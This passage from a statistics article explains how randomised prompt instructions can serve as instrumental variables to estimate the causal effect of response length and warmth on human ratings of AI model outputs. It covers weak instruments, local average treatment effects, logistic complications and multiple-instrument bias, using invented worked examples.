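Suppose a study collects 8,000 independent ratings of a model's responses on a 100-point scale. The model wrote half of the responses with an instruction to answer in detail.

| Group | Ratings | Mean length | Mean rating |
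|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4,000 | 200 words | 62.0 |
| "Answer in detail" | 4,000 | 260 words | 63.5 |

The instruction raises the average rating by 1.5 points and the average length by 60 words. Measured in hundreds of words, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{63.5 - 62.0}{2.6 - 2.0} = \frac{1.5}{0.6} = 2.5 \text{ points per 100 words}.$$

Suppose an ordinary regression on the same ratings gives 5 points per 100 words. If the four conditions hold and the effect is the same everywhere, half of that figure comes from other things that usually accompany length.

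If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 after $2.5 L_i$ is subtracted from each, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of $20\sqrt{1/4000 + 1/4000} \approx 0.45$ points. Dividing by 0.6 gives a standard error of about 0.75 points per 100 words for the estimated effect. The 95% interval is $2.5 \pm 1.96 \times 0.75$, or about 1.0 to 4.0. This interval excludes zero, so the study shows that length has some effect, but the effect could be small or nearly as large as the correlation suggested.

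The ordinary regression has a much smaller standard error, about 0.22 if the lengths have an overall standard deviation of 100 words. This is because it uses all the variation in length, whereas the instrument uses only the 60-word shift. But the regression's estimate is biased, and collecting more ratings would narrow its confidence interval without removing the bias.

We can also test whether chance explains the gap between 2.5 and 5. Angrist and Imbens cite another of Durbin's results, that the variance of the gap equals the difference between the two estimates' variances if the ordinary regression is unbiased. Here that difference is $0.745^2 - 0.222^2 \approx 0.51$, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.71. The observed gap is 3.5 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Confounding is the obvious explanation, though the two estimates could also differ because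 length matters less in the cases the instruction changed.

Software for two-stage least squares calculates the right standard error. Running the two regressions by hand gives the right estimate but, as Burgess and colleagues warn, the wrong standard error, because the second regression treats the predicted length as if it were the actual length. The difference is small in this example (0.76 instead of 0.75) but could be larger in others.

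The calculation also assumes that the ratings are independent, so if each person gives several, the researcher must cluster the standard errors by participant. A study that randomised the instruction separately for each response in a conversation could easily adapt Chen and colleagues' PRISM regression by replacing actual length with predicted length and keeping the terms for conversation, model and screen position.

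### Which length to use

The denominator should be the actual change in response length, not the requested change, because models follow length instructions only loosely. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that at the longest of four target lengths, 800 characters, the base version of a model wrote a median of 1,062 characters and a version trained for compliance wrote a median of 620. If the instruction in the invented study had asked for 100 extra words, dividing by the requested change would give 1.5 points per 100 words instead of 2.5.

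Putting both the assignment and the actual length into one ordinary regression would also give a misleading coefficient on length. Length would still be confounded, because within each group the longer responses are the ones where the model had more to say. The coefficient on the assignment would be misleading too. An uninstructed response of 260 words probably answers a bigger question than an instructed one of the same length, so comparing them undoes the randomisation. The Korean study ran into a similar problem when examining why training had changed how often the model included certain disclosures. Conditioning on length over-adjusted, because the training had itself changed length, so the study assigned length through the prompt.

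Random errors in measuring the feature pull the estimate towards zero in an ordinary regression, but Burgess and colleagues note that they don't bias two-stage least squares. This is useful for features such as warmth, which a researcher might measure by asking an AI judge for a score. If the scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors average out within each group, and the differences between groups in average warmth and average rating stay correct. However, the errors must be unrelated to the instruction. If the judge counts exclamation marks as warmth and the instruction produces more of them, the first-stage estimate will be too large and the estimated effect of warmth too small.

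### Whose effect the ratio measures

So far we have assumed that every extra word has the same effect on the rating. But length may raise the rating a lot when someone asks how to repair a bicycle and not at all when they ask for a capital city. The ratio then averages the effect over some cases and leaves out others.

Return to the simple version in which a response is either short ($D_i = 0$) or long ($D_i = 1$), with ratings $Y_i(0)$ and $Y_i(1)$. Let $D_i(1)$ and $D_i(0)$ be the kinds of response the model would write with and without the instruction. Under random assignment and exclusion, the intention-to-treat effect is

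$$E\big[(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0))\,(D_i(1) - D_i(0))\big].$$

The second bracket is zero when the instruction changes nothing, so those cases drop out. It is 1 when the instruction turns a short response into a long one and −1 when it does the opposite, so the two kinds of cases can offset each other. Suppose the instruction lengthens 40% of responses, for which length is worth 3 points, and shortens another 20%, for which length is worth 6 points. The average rating changes by $0.4 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 6 = 0$, even though every one of these raters prefers the longer version.

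Monotonicity rules this out. Only the lengthened cases remain, and dividing by their share gives

$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[D \mid Z=1] - E[D \mid Z=0]} = E\big[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid D_i(1) > D_i(0)\big].$$

This is the local average treatment effect, and the equation is the main theorem of Imbens and Angrist. One of their examples is the Vietnam draft lottery, which researchers have used to estimate how military service affects earnings. The estimate applies only to men whose place in the lottery decided whether they served, so it leaves out volunteers, who would have served anyway. In a study of AI responses, the estimate likewise leaves out questions that get a long answer with or without the instruction.

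Length isn't really a matter of short or long, and the later paper by the same two economists deals with treatments that come in amounts. If $Y_i(j)$ is the rating at a length of $j$ words, the Wald ratio equals

$$\sum_j w_j\, E\big[Y_i(j) - Y_i(j-1) \mid L_i(1) \geq j > L_i(0)\big], \qquad w_j = \frac{P(L_i(1) \geq j > L_i(0))}{\sum_k P(L_i(1) \geq k > L_i(0))}.$$

For example, the weight on the effect of the 250th word is proportional to the share of cases in which the instruction lengthens a response from under 250 words to 250 or more. Angrist and Imbens call the weighted average of these effects the average causal response. The effect of length doesn't have to be linear, but each case counts in proportion to the number of words the instruction adds.

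In the invented study, suppose the instruction adds 100 words to the answers for half of the prompts and 20 words to the answers for the other half, an average of 60. Suppose also that an extra 100 words raises the rating by 3 points for the first kind of prompt and has no effect for the second. The first kind accounts for 100 of every 120 added words, so the ratio is $\frac{5}{6} \times 3 + \frac{1}{6} \times 0 = 2.5$, whereas a simple average over prompts would be 1.5.

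Changing the regression can also change the weights. Angrist and Imbens show that if the first stage lets the instruction's effect differ by kind of prompt, two-stage least squares weights each kind by the variance of its predicted treatment. Here, each kind is weighted by the square of the added length, so the responsive prompts count 25 times as much as the others instead of five times, and the estimate rises to 2.9. A researcher should choose between these versions before seeing the ratings.

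Angrist and Imbens applied their formula to the effect of schooling on wages. American school laws let pupils leave at 16, and children born early in the year started school at an older age, so they could leave with less schooling. Among men born in the 1920s, those born in the first quarter of the year had on average 0.18 fewer years of education than those born in the fourth quarter, and earned about 0.9% less. The ratio of these differences implies a return of 5.3% for each year of school. But the weights fell mostly between 8 and 12 years of schooling, and being born late in the year led at most about 2% of the men to complete eleventh grade. The estimate therefore describes teenagers whom the law kept in school, and is little evidence of the value of a degree. Similarly, if an instruction lengthens responses from around 200 words to around 260, we learn little about the effect of length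 on ratings at 800 words.

The weights are also a reason not to reduce length to "over 250 words" and "under 250 words" before estimating. If the instruction pushes 30% of responses past 250 words, the ratio becomes $1.5/0.3 = 5$ points for being long. But some responses grew from 100 words to 200, and any improvement in their ratings adds to the numerator without adding to the denominator. The estimate then wrongly includes that improvement in the effect of passing 250 words.

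Two valid instruments can also give different estimates, because "answer in detail" and "give examples" may lengthen responses to different sets of questions. Disagreement between them therefore does not prove that either violates the exclusion restriction.

### Reading both versions

Angrist and Imbens could not identify the men whose birth quarter had changed their schooling, just as nobody could identify the compliers in the vaccine study, so they could only check monotonicity indirectly. If a late birthday never reduces anyone's schooling, the share of men with at least a given number of years of schooling should be no lower in the fourth-quarter group, whatever that number is. The data passed this check, but they could have passed even if a late birthday had reduced some men's schooling.

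With AI responses, the researcher can observe both $L_i(1)$ and $L_i(0)$ for every case, because in the protocol described earlier the model writes both versions before a coin toss decides which one the rater sees. The researcher can then count the pairs in which the instructed version is longer, equal or shorter, calculate the weights exactly, and see which kinds of question account for most of the weight. If nearly all of the weight comes from requests for advice, the estimate mostly measures the effect of length on ratings of advice.

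The comparison is exact only for the two responses the coin toss chose between. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which analyses the use of AI models as stand-ins for people in experiments, treats a model's output as a random draw whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. If a study saved only the response the rater saw, running the prompt again with the other instruction gives one possible alternative, not the text the rater would otherwise have read. Several draws for each prompt and condition would show how the instruction usually changes responses to that prompt.

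Chance alone can make monotonicity fail in some pairs. Suppose repeated answers to a question vary in length with a standard deviation of 40 words, and the instruction adds 60 words on average. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed and the two draws are independent, the instructed answer will be shorter in about one pair in seven. This does little harm if the value of an extra word depends on the question and the rater but not on which draw came up. The chance differences then cancel within each question, and the estimate remains a proper weighted average as long as the instruction lengthens the typical answer to every question.

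It is more worrying when the instruction consistently shortens answers to a particular kind of question. The researcher could use a pilot to decide which kinds of question to drop. If the instructed version came out shorter only in individual pairs, it is better to keep those pairs and report how common they are. Dropping them, like dropping a kind of question, would be fair to both groups, since both texts existed before the coin toss. But it would select pairs partly on chance variation in length, and a response that happens to be long may also happen to contain more facts.

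### When raters choose between two responses

Much preference data consists of choices between two responses rather than scores, so the natural approach is to work with the differences between the responses. Only the difference in reward matters in the Bradley-Terry model, so anything the two responses share cancels, including the prompt and how generous the rater generally is. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log odds of winning are the same weighted sum of the differences in those features. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) traces this use of explanatory variables to Springall in 1973. Some influences belong to the comparison rather than to either response, and *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives home advantage in sport and position in a list of search results as examples.

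Researchers often control for length. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), for instance, uses a logistic model that includes the difference in word count to estimate how various features relate to preferences. This keeps a feature from seeming to be preferred merely because it appears in longer responses, but the word-count coefficient is confounded in the same way as the length coefficient from PRISM.

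*JudgmentBench* (2026) goes further and changes the lengths. In its original human comparisons, the longer output was almost always the better one (99.3% of the time), while the human judges chose the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers reversed the length advantage by having the model write new outputs to requested word counts, then asked returning judges to compare the pairs again. A simple statistical model splits the result into a part due to length, which changes sign, and a part due to quality, which stays the same. *JudgmentBench* states that this does not separate length bias from substance, because rewriting to a word count may also change quality. This is a failure of exclusion, and randomly assigning the word counts would not remove it.

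For an instrumental-variable study, the most efficient arrangement is to give the instruction to exactly one of the two responses and toss a coin to decide whether it appears as A or B. If a separate coin decided the instruction for each response, half of the pairs would have it on both sides or neither, and would contribute only noise. Let $\Delta Z$ be 1 if A is the instructed response and −1 if B is, let $\Delta L = L_A - L_B$, and let $C$ be 1 if the rater chooses A. The Wald ratio becomes

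$$\frac{E[C \mid \Delta Z = 1] - E[C \mid \Delta Z = -1]}{E[\Delta L \mid \Delta Z = 1] - E[\Delta L \mid \Delta Z = -1]}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A wins 55% of the time when it is the instructed response and 49% when B is. A is 60 words longer than B in the first case and 60 words shorter in the second. The estimate is $0.06/1.2 = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points for every 100 words. A also has a small advantage from its position and wins 52% overall, but this advantage cancels in the subtraction. With 8,000 independent choices, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

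This is a linear probability model, which assumes that the chance of winning changes linearly with the difference in length. That can't be literally true, because a lead of 1,100 words would add 55 points to an even chance and predict a 105% chance of winning. If the four conditions hold for the differences, the estimate can still be read as a weighted average change in probability over the comparisons in the study. The estimate doesn't carry over well to comparisons where one response is much more likely to win. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55% adds about 0.2 to its log odds, but the same increase in log odds would raise a 90% chance only to about 91.7%.

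### Why the logistic version goes wrong

A logistic regression keeps the Bradley-Terry curve that reward models use, but if the first-stage prediction, $\Delta\hat L$, replaces $\Delta L$ in it, the estimate may not approach the right answer however much data one collects. Econometricians call this replacement predictor substitution. *Two-stage residual inclusion estimation* (Terza, Basu and Rathouz, 2008) showed that it is generally inconsistent in nonlinear models.

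To see why, suppose the log odds that A wins are $\beta \Delta L + u$, where $u$ stands for all the other differences between the responses. Replacing $\Delta L$ with $\Delta\hat L$, where $\Delta L = \Delta\hat L + v$, leaves $\beta v + u$ out of the regression. In a linear regression this does no harm, because under random assignment and exclusion the omitted part has the same average whichever response got the instruction. In a logistic regression it matters, because the log odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log odds. Suppose that $\beta\Delta\hat L$ is 1, and that the omitted part is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Response A then wins 95% of the time in half of the cases and 27% in the other half, so its overall win rate is 61%. This corresponds to log odds of 0.45 rather than 1.

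Some of this flattening would occur even in an experiment that set length directly, because a logistic coefficient depends on which other influences the model includes. A researcher who reports an effect in log odds therefore has to say what it is conditional on. Vansteelandt, Bowden and colleagues (2011), in *On Instrumental Variables Estimation of Causal Odds Ratios*, consider an effect that already averages over the unmeasured influences, given the treatment and the instrument. For a normally distributed treatment with constant variance, they find that predictor substitution estimates approximately

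$$\frac{\psi}{\sqrt{1 + c^2 \beta_x^2 \sigma_x^2}}, \qquad c = \frac{16\sqrt{3}}{15\pi} \approx 0.59,$$

where $\psi$ is the true effect. Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the treatment that remains once the assignment is known, and $\beta_x$ is the strength of its association with the outcome. If a difference in length of one such standard deviation goes with a change of 0.2 in log odds, the estimate is less than 1% too small. If it goes with a change of 2, the estimate is 35% too small. For most plausible effects of length, then, this particular bias is probably minor. It also disappears when length has no effect at all, so a test of whether the effect is zero remains valid.

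Terza and colleagues recommend keeping the actual difference in length in the logistic regression and adding the first-stage residual, $\hat v = \Delta L - \Delta\hat L$, as a second variable. This is two-stage residual inclusion, often called a control function. If a response is longer than its assignment predicts, another factor probably made it longer, such as a topic on which the model has a lot of information. The residual is meant to control for that factor.

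Vansteelandt and colleagues assume that length equals a function of the assignment plus $v$, that the confounding influences equal a multiple of $v$ plus noise, and that this noise follows a logistic distribution. For AI responses, the second assumption means that each unexpected extra word brings the same average improvement in everything else, whatever the question. This may fail if unexpected words add useful steps to programming answers but only padding to small talk. The first assumption can also fail. In the earlier example, the instruction added 100 words to some answers and 20 to others. If the first stage predicts an increase of 60 words for all of them and doesn't include the kind of prompt, the meaning of its residuals depends on the assignment. This is easy to check with saved pairs.

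Researchers disagree about whether those assumptions are tolerable. Terza's guide to the method, *Two-stage residual inclusion estimation* (2017), explicitly assumes that the researcher has specified both regressions correctly. Burgess and colleagues consider the required model unrealistic and advise against including the residuals, partly because it is unclear which odds ratio the result estimates. The consistency proof in *Control Function Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonlinear Causal Effect Models* (2016) also assumes a correct first stage. By contrast, two-stage least squares with a continuous outcome and a linear effect remains consistent even when the first stage has the wrong form.

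For studies of raters, the linear probability model is therefore the better main analysis. It needs robust standard errors because the noise in a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. A researcher who needs log odds, perhaps to compare the result with a reward model, can divide the difference in log odds between the two assignments by the difference in length. In the invented study of choices, this gives about 0.2 per 100 words, which at even odds is the same 5 percentage points as before. The control function can serve as a further check if its standard errors account for the first stage. *One-Sample Mendelian Randomization and Instrumental Variable Analyses in R and Stata* (2026) presents software that does this by estimating both stages together. The software's output also includes a coefficient on the first-stage residual, which is not a causal effect.

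## Weak instruments and sample size

A subtle perturbation is useful because it changes little in the response besides the feature it targets. Telling a model to "answer fully" is less likely to add headings or change the tone than telling it to "answer in detail". But it will probably also add fewer words. The estimate divides the change in ratings by the change in length, so a smaller change in length magnifies both the noise in the ratings and any effect the instruction has on them other than through length.

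Suppose the subtle instruction adds 3 words on average, instead of the 60 in the invented study. Each group again has 4,000 ratings, and response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. The difference in average length then has a standard error of $100\sqrt{2/4000} \approx 2.236$ words, so a difference of 3 words could easily be chance. Researchers usually measure the strength of a first stage with the F statistic. For a single instrument, this is the square of the estimated change divided by its standard error:

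$$F_{\text{3 words}} = \left(\frac{3}{2.236}\right)^2 \approx 1.8, \qquad F_{\text{60 words}} = \left(\frac{60}{2.236}\right)^2 \approx 720.$$

The standard error of the estimated effect grows twentyfold, from 0.75 to about 15 points per 100 words. A 95% interval would extend 29 points on either side of the estimate, which would rule out almost nothing on a 100-point scale. Matching the precision of the 60-word study would take 400 times as many ratings, or 3.2 million.

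### Why the usual interval can mislead

The usual standard error relies on the ratio being nearly linear in the two differences. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, explain that this approximation fails when the denominator can be close to zero. With a true change of 3 words, the instructed responses would be shorter on average in about 9% of studies, which reverses the sign of the estimate. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, does not generally solve the problem.

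Weakness also biases the estimate towards the ordinary regression. When chance makes the instructed group's responses longer, the extra words come mostly from questions on which the model had more to say, so they bring extra facts with them. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, give a formula for this. If $t$ is the estimated change in length divided by its standard error, and $t_0$ is the value that the true change would give, the average error of the estimate is

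$$(\beta_{\text{OLS}} - \beta)\,\frac{t - t_0}{t},$$

where $\beta_{\text{OLS}}$ is the ordinary regression's answer. In the invented study, the true effect is 2.5 points and the ordinary regression gives 5. If the instruction truly adds 3 words but the groups happen to differ by 6, the error is half of the gap, and the estimate centres on 3.75. If the groups differ by less than 3 words, the error goes the other way. An instrument with no effect on length gives estimates centred on the ordinary regression, so agreement between the two methods is not reassuring when the first stage is weak.

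### How large F should be

The common rule of thumb is that F should exceed 10. Economists usually trace it to Staiger and Stock (1997). Their paper, *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, showed that the standard approximations can fail when F is small, even in a sample of 329,000 people. In 2005, Stock and Yogo developed formal thresholds that depend on how much error the researcher will tolerate. Suppose a study has a single instrument and uses a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. Andrews and colleagues report a threshold of 8.96 if the researcher will tolerate a rejection rate of up to 15%. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (Keane and Neal, 2021) gives 16.4 for a limit of 10%. So when F is just above 10, a 95% confidence interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

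In a 2020 draft, Lee and colleagues calculated that F must exceed 104.7 to guarantee that the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, has its stated coverage. Keeping the threshold at 10 would mean replacing 1.96 with 3.43. The published version, *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2022), presents a smoother correction called tF, which multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on F. The factor is about 1.75 when F is 10 and falls to 1 when F reaches 104.7. In a sample of 61 economics papers, the correction enlarged at least a quarter of the standard errors by 49% or more.

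These thresholds protect against the worst possible confounding. Angrist and Kolesár consider that case unrealistic. They measure confounding by the correlation, $\rho$, between the unexplained parts of the feature and the outcome. With one instrument, however weak, the usual 5% test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time if $\rho$ is below 0.565 in absolute value, and at most 10% of the time if it is below 0.76. The estimate becomes more biased as the instrument weakens, but its confidence interval widens fast enough to compensate. In the three well-known economic studies they examined, $\rho$ never exceeded 0.47.

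Ratings of AI responses are probably in the safe range too, because they are noisy and any one feature explains little of them. In the invented study,

$$\rho \approx \frac{\text{SD of length}}{\text{SD of unexplained rating}}\,(\beta_{\text{OLS}} - \beta) = \frac{1}{20}\,(5 - 2.5) = 0.125,$$

with length in hundreds of words. To reach 0.565, the ordinary regression would have to be wrong by more than 11 points per 100 words. Still, this calculation requires a guess at the true effect, and Andrews and colleagues found less reassuring results when they allowed for uncertainty about such quantities. In simulations based on published single-instrument studies, the 5% test rejected at most 7.1% of the time at the estimated values, but more than 40% of the time in the worst case consistent with the data.

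Both research groups warn against discarding results because F is low. In the 3-word study, F would exceed 10 with the expected sign only about 3% of the time, when the groups happened to differ by more than 7 words. By the formula above, estimates from those samples would centre on 3.9 or higher. Andrews and colleagues found that dropping simulated samples with F below 10 raised the highest error rate of the 5% test from under 35% to over 70%. A pilot avoids this problem because it uses separate responses. The researcher can try several instructions, choose one with a strong effect, and report the main study whatever its F is.

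### Anderson-Rubin intervals

A method that Anderson and Rubin published in 1949 gives valid intervals with any strength of instrument. The researcher takes a candidate effect, $\beta_0$, subtracts $\beta_0 L_i$ from every rating, and tests whether the two groups' averages still differ. If the candidate is correct, random assignment and exclusion ensure that only chance differences remain. The 95% interval contains every candidate that passes the test

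$$\frac{|\hat\delta - \hat\pi\beta_0|}{\text{SE}(\hat\delta - \hat\pi\beta_0)} \leq 1.96,$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the difference in average rating and $\hat\pi$ is the difference in average length. The test never divides by $\hat\pi$, so it works even if the true change in length is zero.

The table compares the two kinds of interval for different changes in length. Every row uses 4,000 ratings per group, an estimated effect of 2.5 points per 100 words, and the same confounding as before.

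| Change in length | F | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Anderson-Rubin interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 1.8 | 14.9 | −26.7 to 31.7 | Every value |
| 6 words | 7.2 | 7.5 | −12.1 to 17.1 | −21.9 to 21.2 |
| 15 words | 45 | 3.0 | −3.3 to 8.3 | −3.8 to 8.4 |
| 60 words | 720 | 0.75 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |

The interval in the first row is unbounded because the change in length is not statistically significant. When $\beta_0$ is very large, positive or negative, $\beta_0 L_i$ is much larger than the rating, so the test in effect checks whether the groups differ in length. If that difference could be chance (F below 3.84), the test cannot reject very large effects in either direction. An unbounded interval is sensible here because we can't use ratings to estimate the effect of a change in length that may not have happened.

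Ratings may differ significantly between groups while response lengths do not. The Anderson-Rubin set then excludes zero and nearby values but extends to infinity in both directions. This pattern is a reason to suspect that the instruction affected ratings through something other than length.

Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting Anderson-Rubin intervals in every single-instrument study, because they lose no efficiency when the instrument is strong. In 32 published results, these intervals were on average 56.5% longer than the usual ones, but only 0.04% longer where the reported F exceeded 50. Angrist and Kolesár think the extra length is not justified when confounding is moderate. A study of raters can largely avoid the extra length by using an instruction with a strong effect, as the last row of the table shows.

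### Strong instruments with too few ratings

A large F shows that the instruction changed the feature, but the study may still be too small to measure the effect on ratings precisely. Suppose "answer in detail" again adds 60 words, in a study with only 200 ratings per group. F is 36, well above the older thresholds, but the standard error is 3.3 points per 100 words, so an estimate of 2.5 has an interval from −4.0 to 9.0.

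For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the number of independent ratings needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{(\beta\pi)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, $\beta$ is the effect of the feature, and $\pi$ is the change in the feature. The product $\beta\pi$ is the intention-to-treat effect. With $\sigma = 20$ and a 60-word change, the study needs about 2,800 ratings per group to detect an effect of 2.5 points per 100 words, and about 17,400 to detect an effect of 1 point. With a 3-word change, even the larger effect needs 1.1 million.

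In studies of AI responses, researchers can strengthen the first stage without collecting more ratings, because they can measure length without raters. Suppose repeated answers to a question vary by 40 words, the subtle instruction adds 3 words whatever the question, and the study saved both versions of the response to each of 8,000 prompts. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes differences between questions and raises F from 1.8 to about 22. Generating another 25 pairs for each prompt would raise it above 500. Dividing the difference in ratings by this more precise estimate of the change in length would nearly eliminate the weak-instrument bias, but the standard error of the effect would still be about 15 points, because the noise in the ratings would not change.

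### Several ratings of the same response

The calculations so far treat every rating as independent. Suppose instead that the invented study collected its 8,000 ratings by showing each of 2,000 responses to four people. A response that is unusually clear will probably please all four, so their ratings contain less information than ratings of four different responses. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.3, the variance of the estimate increases by a factor called the design effect:

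$$1 + (4 - 1) \times 0.3 = 1.9.$$

The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.9}$, from 0.75 to about 1.03, and the interval widens from 1.0–4.0 to about 0.5–4.5. The 8,000 ratings give about as much information as 4,200 independent ones. Adding more raters per response would help only a little, because even unlimited ratings of the same 2,000 responses would leave a standard error of about 0.82, compared with 0.75 from rating 8,000 responses once each.

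Clustering affects the first stage even more, because all four people read a text of the same length. The 8,000 rows contain only 2,000 independent lengths, so the correct F is 180. Software that treats the rows as independent would report 720. The difference is harmless here, but for an instruction that added 15 words, the software would report 45 when the correct F is about 11. The tF correction remains valid with clustered data if the researcher uses clustered standard errors for both the first stage and the estimated effect.

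### Fifty prompts instead of one

A researcher might try to make up for a subtle instruction by using many versions of it. Suppose there are 50 prompt variants, each with 160 of the 8,000 ratings. Half of the variants lengthen responses by 10 words and half shorten them by 10. If the researcher enters every variant as a separate instrument, the first stage predicts each response's length from the average length for its variant. With 160 responses per variant, that average has a standard error of about 8 words, nearly as large as the 10-word effect.

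These chance errors carry confounding into the second stage. A variant whose responses happened to be long probably got questions that called for longer answers. Staiger and Stock show that, with several instruments, the bias of two-stage least squares is roughly $1/F$ of the ordinary regression's bias. Here $F$ is about 2.6, so the estimate centres on roughly 3.5, which is 38% of the way from the true effect of 2.5 to the ordinary regression's estimate of 5.

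Adding more variants of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. With 1,000 variants and 160,000 ratings, the interval would be about 2.7 to 4.2, which excludes the true effect. A single weak instrument at least produces a wide interval, so readers can see that the estimate is uncertain.

Economists discovered this problem in the quarter-of-birth research on schooling and wages. Staiger and Stock reanalysed data on men born in the 1930s. With 178 instruments, made by combining quarter of birth with year and state of birth, F was 1.9 and the two-stage least squares estimate was that each year of schooling raised earnings by 8.1%. The estimate was 6.3% with ordinary regression and 9.8% with limited information maximum likelihood (LIML), which is much less biased when there are many instruments. The two-stage estimate was about halfway between the other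 two, as the $1/F$ rule predicts. Angrist and Kolesár describe a test by Bound, Jaeger and Baker, who replaced the men's real birth quarters with random ones and got similar estimates and standard errors from 180 instruments.

The easiest solution is to combine the variants into a single instrument, using what the researcher already knows about them. If 25 were written to lengthen responses and 25 to shorten them, the instrument can be which kind each response received. The two groups differ by 20 words, and F rises from 2.6 to 80 with the same data. The researcher must classify the variants by their wording or from a pilot, because sorting them by the lengths observed in the main study would bring back the chance errors.

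When the variants have no obvious grouping, a jackknife estimator can help remove the bias. It predicts the length of each response from the *other* responses to the same variant, so a response's own chance variation can't affect its prediction. If four people rated the same response, the calculation must leave out all four rows. *Jackknife Instrumental Variable Inference* (2026) cites several estimators for clustered data. But removing the bias doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval. In simulations based on the schooling data, *Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2020) found that the usual tests based on LIML and jackknife estimates were unreliable when the instruments were weak, while a jackknife version of the Anderson-Rubin test kept the correct error rate.

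The ordinary Anderson-Rubin interval needs careful reading with several instruments, because it also tests whether they all imply the same effect. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024) warns that the interval can be narrow because few candidate effects fit all the instruments, even if the data provide little evidence about which is correct. It can even be empty, as it was in three of the four analyses that Staiger and Stock ran for men born in the 1940s. Prompt variants could cause this if some change tone as well as length, or if they lengthen answers to different kinds of question.

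The F statistic also needs adjustment when there are several instruments and the data are clustered or unequally noisy. Andrews and colleagues recommend the "effective F", which reflects how two-stage least squares weights the instruments. The more common robust F gives extra weight to variants that produce very consistent lengths, so it can be large even when two-stage least squares is unreliable. *The Robust F-Statistic as a Test for Weak Instruments* (2023) shows that the robust F is appropriate for a different estimator, which weights the variants as the robust F does and was much less biased in such cases.

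### Pooling hundreds of experiments

Technology companies often have many old experiments that they could use as instruments, but most have small effects, and nobody may have recorded what each one changed. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017) developed a method for this situation in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*. For each test group, they calculate how likely its change in the features would be if the experiment had done nothing. If the change could easily be due to chance, they set it to zero before estimating the second stage.

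To choose the cutoff, they randomly split each test group in half, estimate effects from one half using various cutoffs, and check how well the results predict outcomes in the other half. The two halves received the same treatment but contain different people, so chance confounding in the first half does not help to predict the second. In their simulations, ordinary cross-validation, which tests predictions within one stage of the regression, led to almost no filtering and larger errors.

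Peysakhovich and Eckles tested their method with 798 test groups from Facebook experiments, using seven performance metrics as the features. The first-stage changes came from the real experiments, but they set the metrics' effects on the outcome themselves so they could measure each method's error. Standard two-stage least squares reduced the squared error by more than 70% compared with ordinary regression. Their method reduced it further, almost to the level achievable if the true first stage were known, and beat a Bayesian model that allowed for occasional large effects.

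Filtering worked here, despite the advice not to select results by F, because a few of the Facebook experiments had much larger effects than the rest, so most of the large changes were real. If true effects followed a normal distribution, filtering would leave the bias unchanged, because chance would account for the same share, on average, of large and small changes. Peysakhovich and Eckles also found little improvement over two-stage least squares in artificial data where the experiments' effects on different features were unrelated.

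An AI developer that has run hundreds of system-prompt experiments might have suitable data, if the experiments affected ratings only through the measured features. Fifty rewordings of one mild request probably would not be suitable, because none is likely to have a large effect.

### Several features at once

Estimating the effects of length and warmth together requires at least two instruments that change the two features in different proportions. Suppose that the instruction "answer in detail" adds 60 words and 0.6 points of warmth, while "be friendly" adds 40 words and 0.4 points. Both add 100 words per point of warmth, so comparing the groups cannot separate the two effects, even with millions of ratings.

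Suppose that "be friendly" adds 0.5 points of warmth instead of 0.4. Subtracting 1.2 times the effects of "be friendly" from the effects of "answer in detail" cancels the warmth and leaves 12 words. The estimated effect of length, with warmth held constant, depends entirely on this small difference. With 4,000 ratings in each of three groups (one for each instruction and one with neither) and a standard deviation of 1 point for warmth, the separate F statistics for length and warmth are both above 350. But the standard error for the effect of length is about 4.2 points per 100 words, compared with 0.75 in the original study.

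Separate F statistics for each feature can't show whether the instruments are strong enough. Andrews and colleagues describe two alternatives. The Cragg-Donald statistic tests whether the instruments change the features in sufficiently different ways. Sanderson and Windmeijer's conditional test measures how strongly the instruments predict one feature after accounting for the others. When the features can't be separated, Anderson-Rubin intervals for individual effects become unbounded. *Weak-instrument-robust subvector inference in instrumental variables regression* (2024) proves that this happens to all of the intervals together, so if the instruments can't separate length from warmth, neither effect has a finite interval.

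## When a perturbation changes more than one feature

The exclusion restriction is the hardest of the four conditions to meet with text, because an instruction to answer in detail may add facts, headings and caveats as well as words. If responses get longer and also contain more facts, we can't tell from the ratings whether people were rewarding the length or the facts.

Changes that result from the added length itself do not violate the exclusion restriction. If extra words make a response look thorough, and raters like that, their approval is part of the effect of length. The restriction fails when the instruction changes something that the extra words alone would not have changed.

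AI models often change other features of a text even when the prompt asks them not to. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite 64 texts, including news articles and passages from novels, with 32 sets of goals for each, such as making the text much more formal and slightly longer. They used fixed rules to measure formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length, then compared the direction of the actual change with that of the requested one. A score of 0 means the text changed only as requested, and 1 means all the change was off-target.

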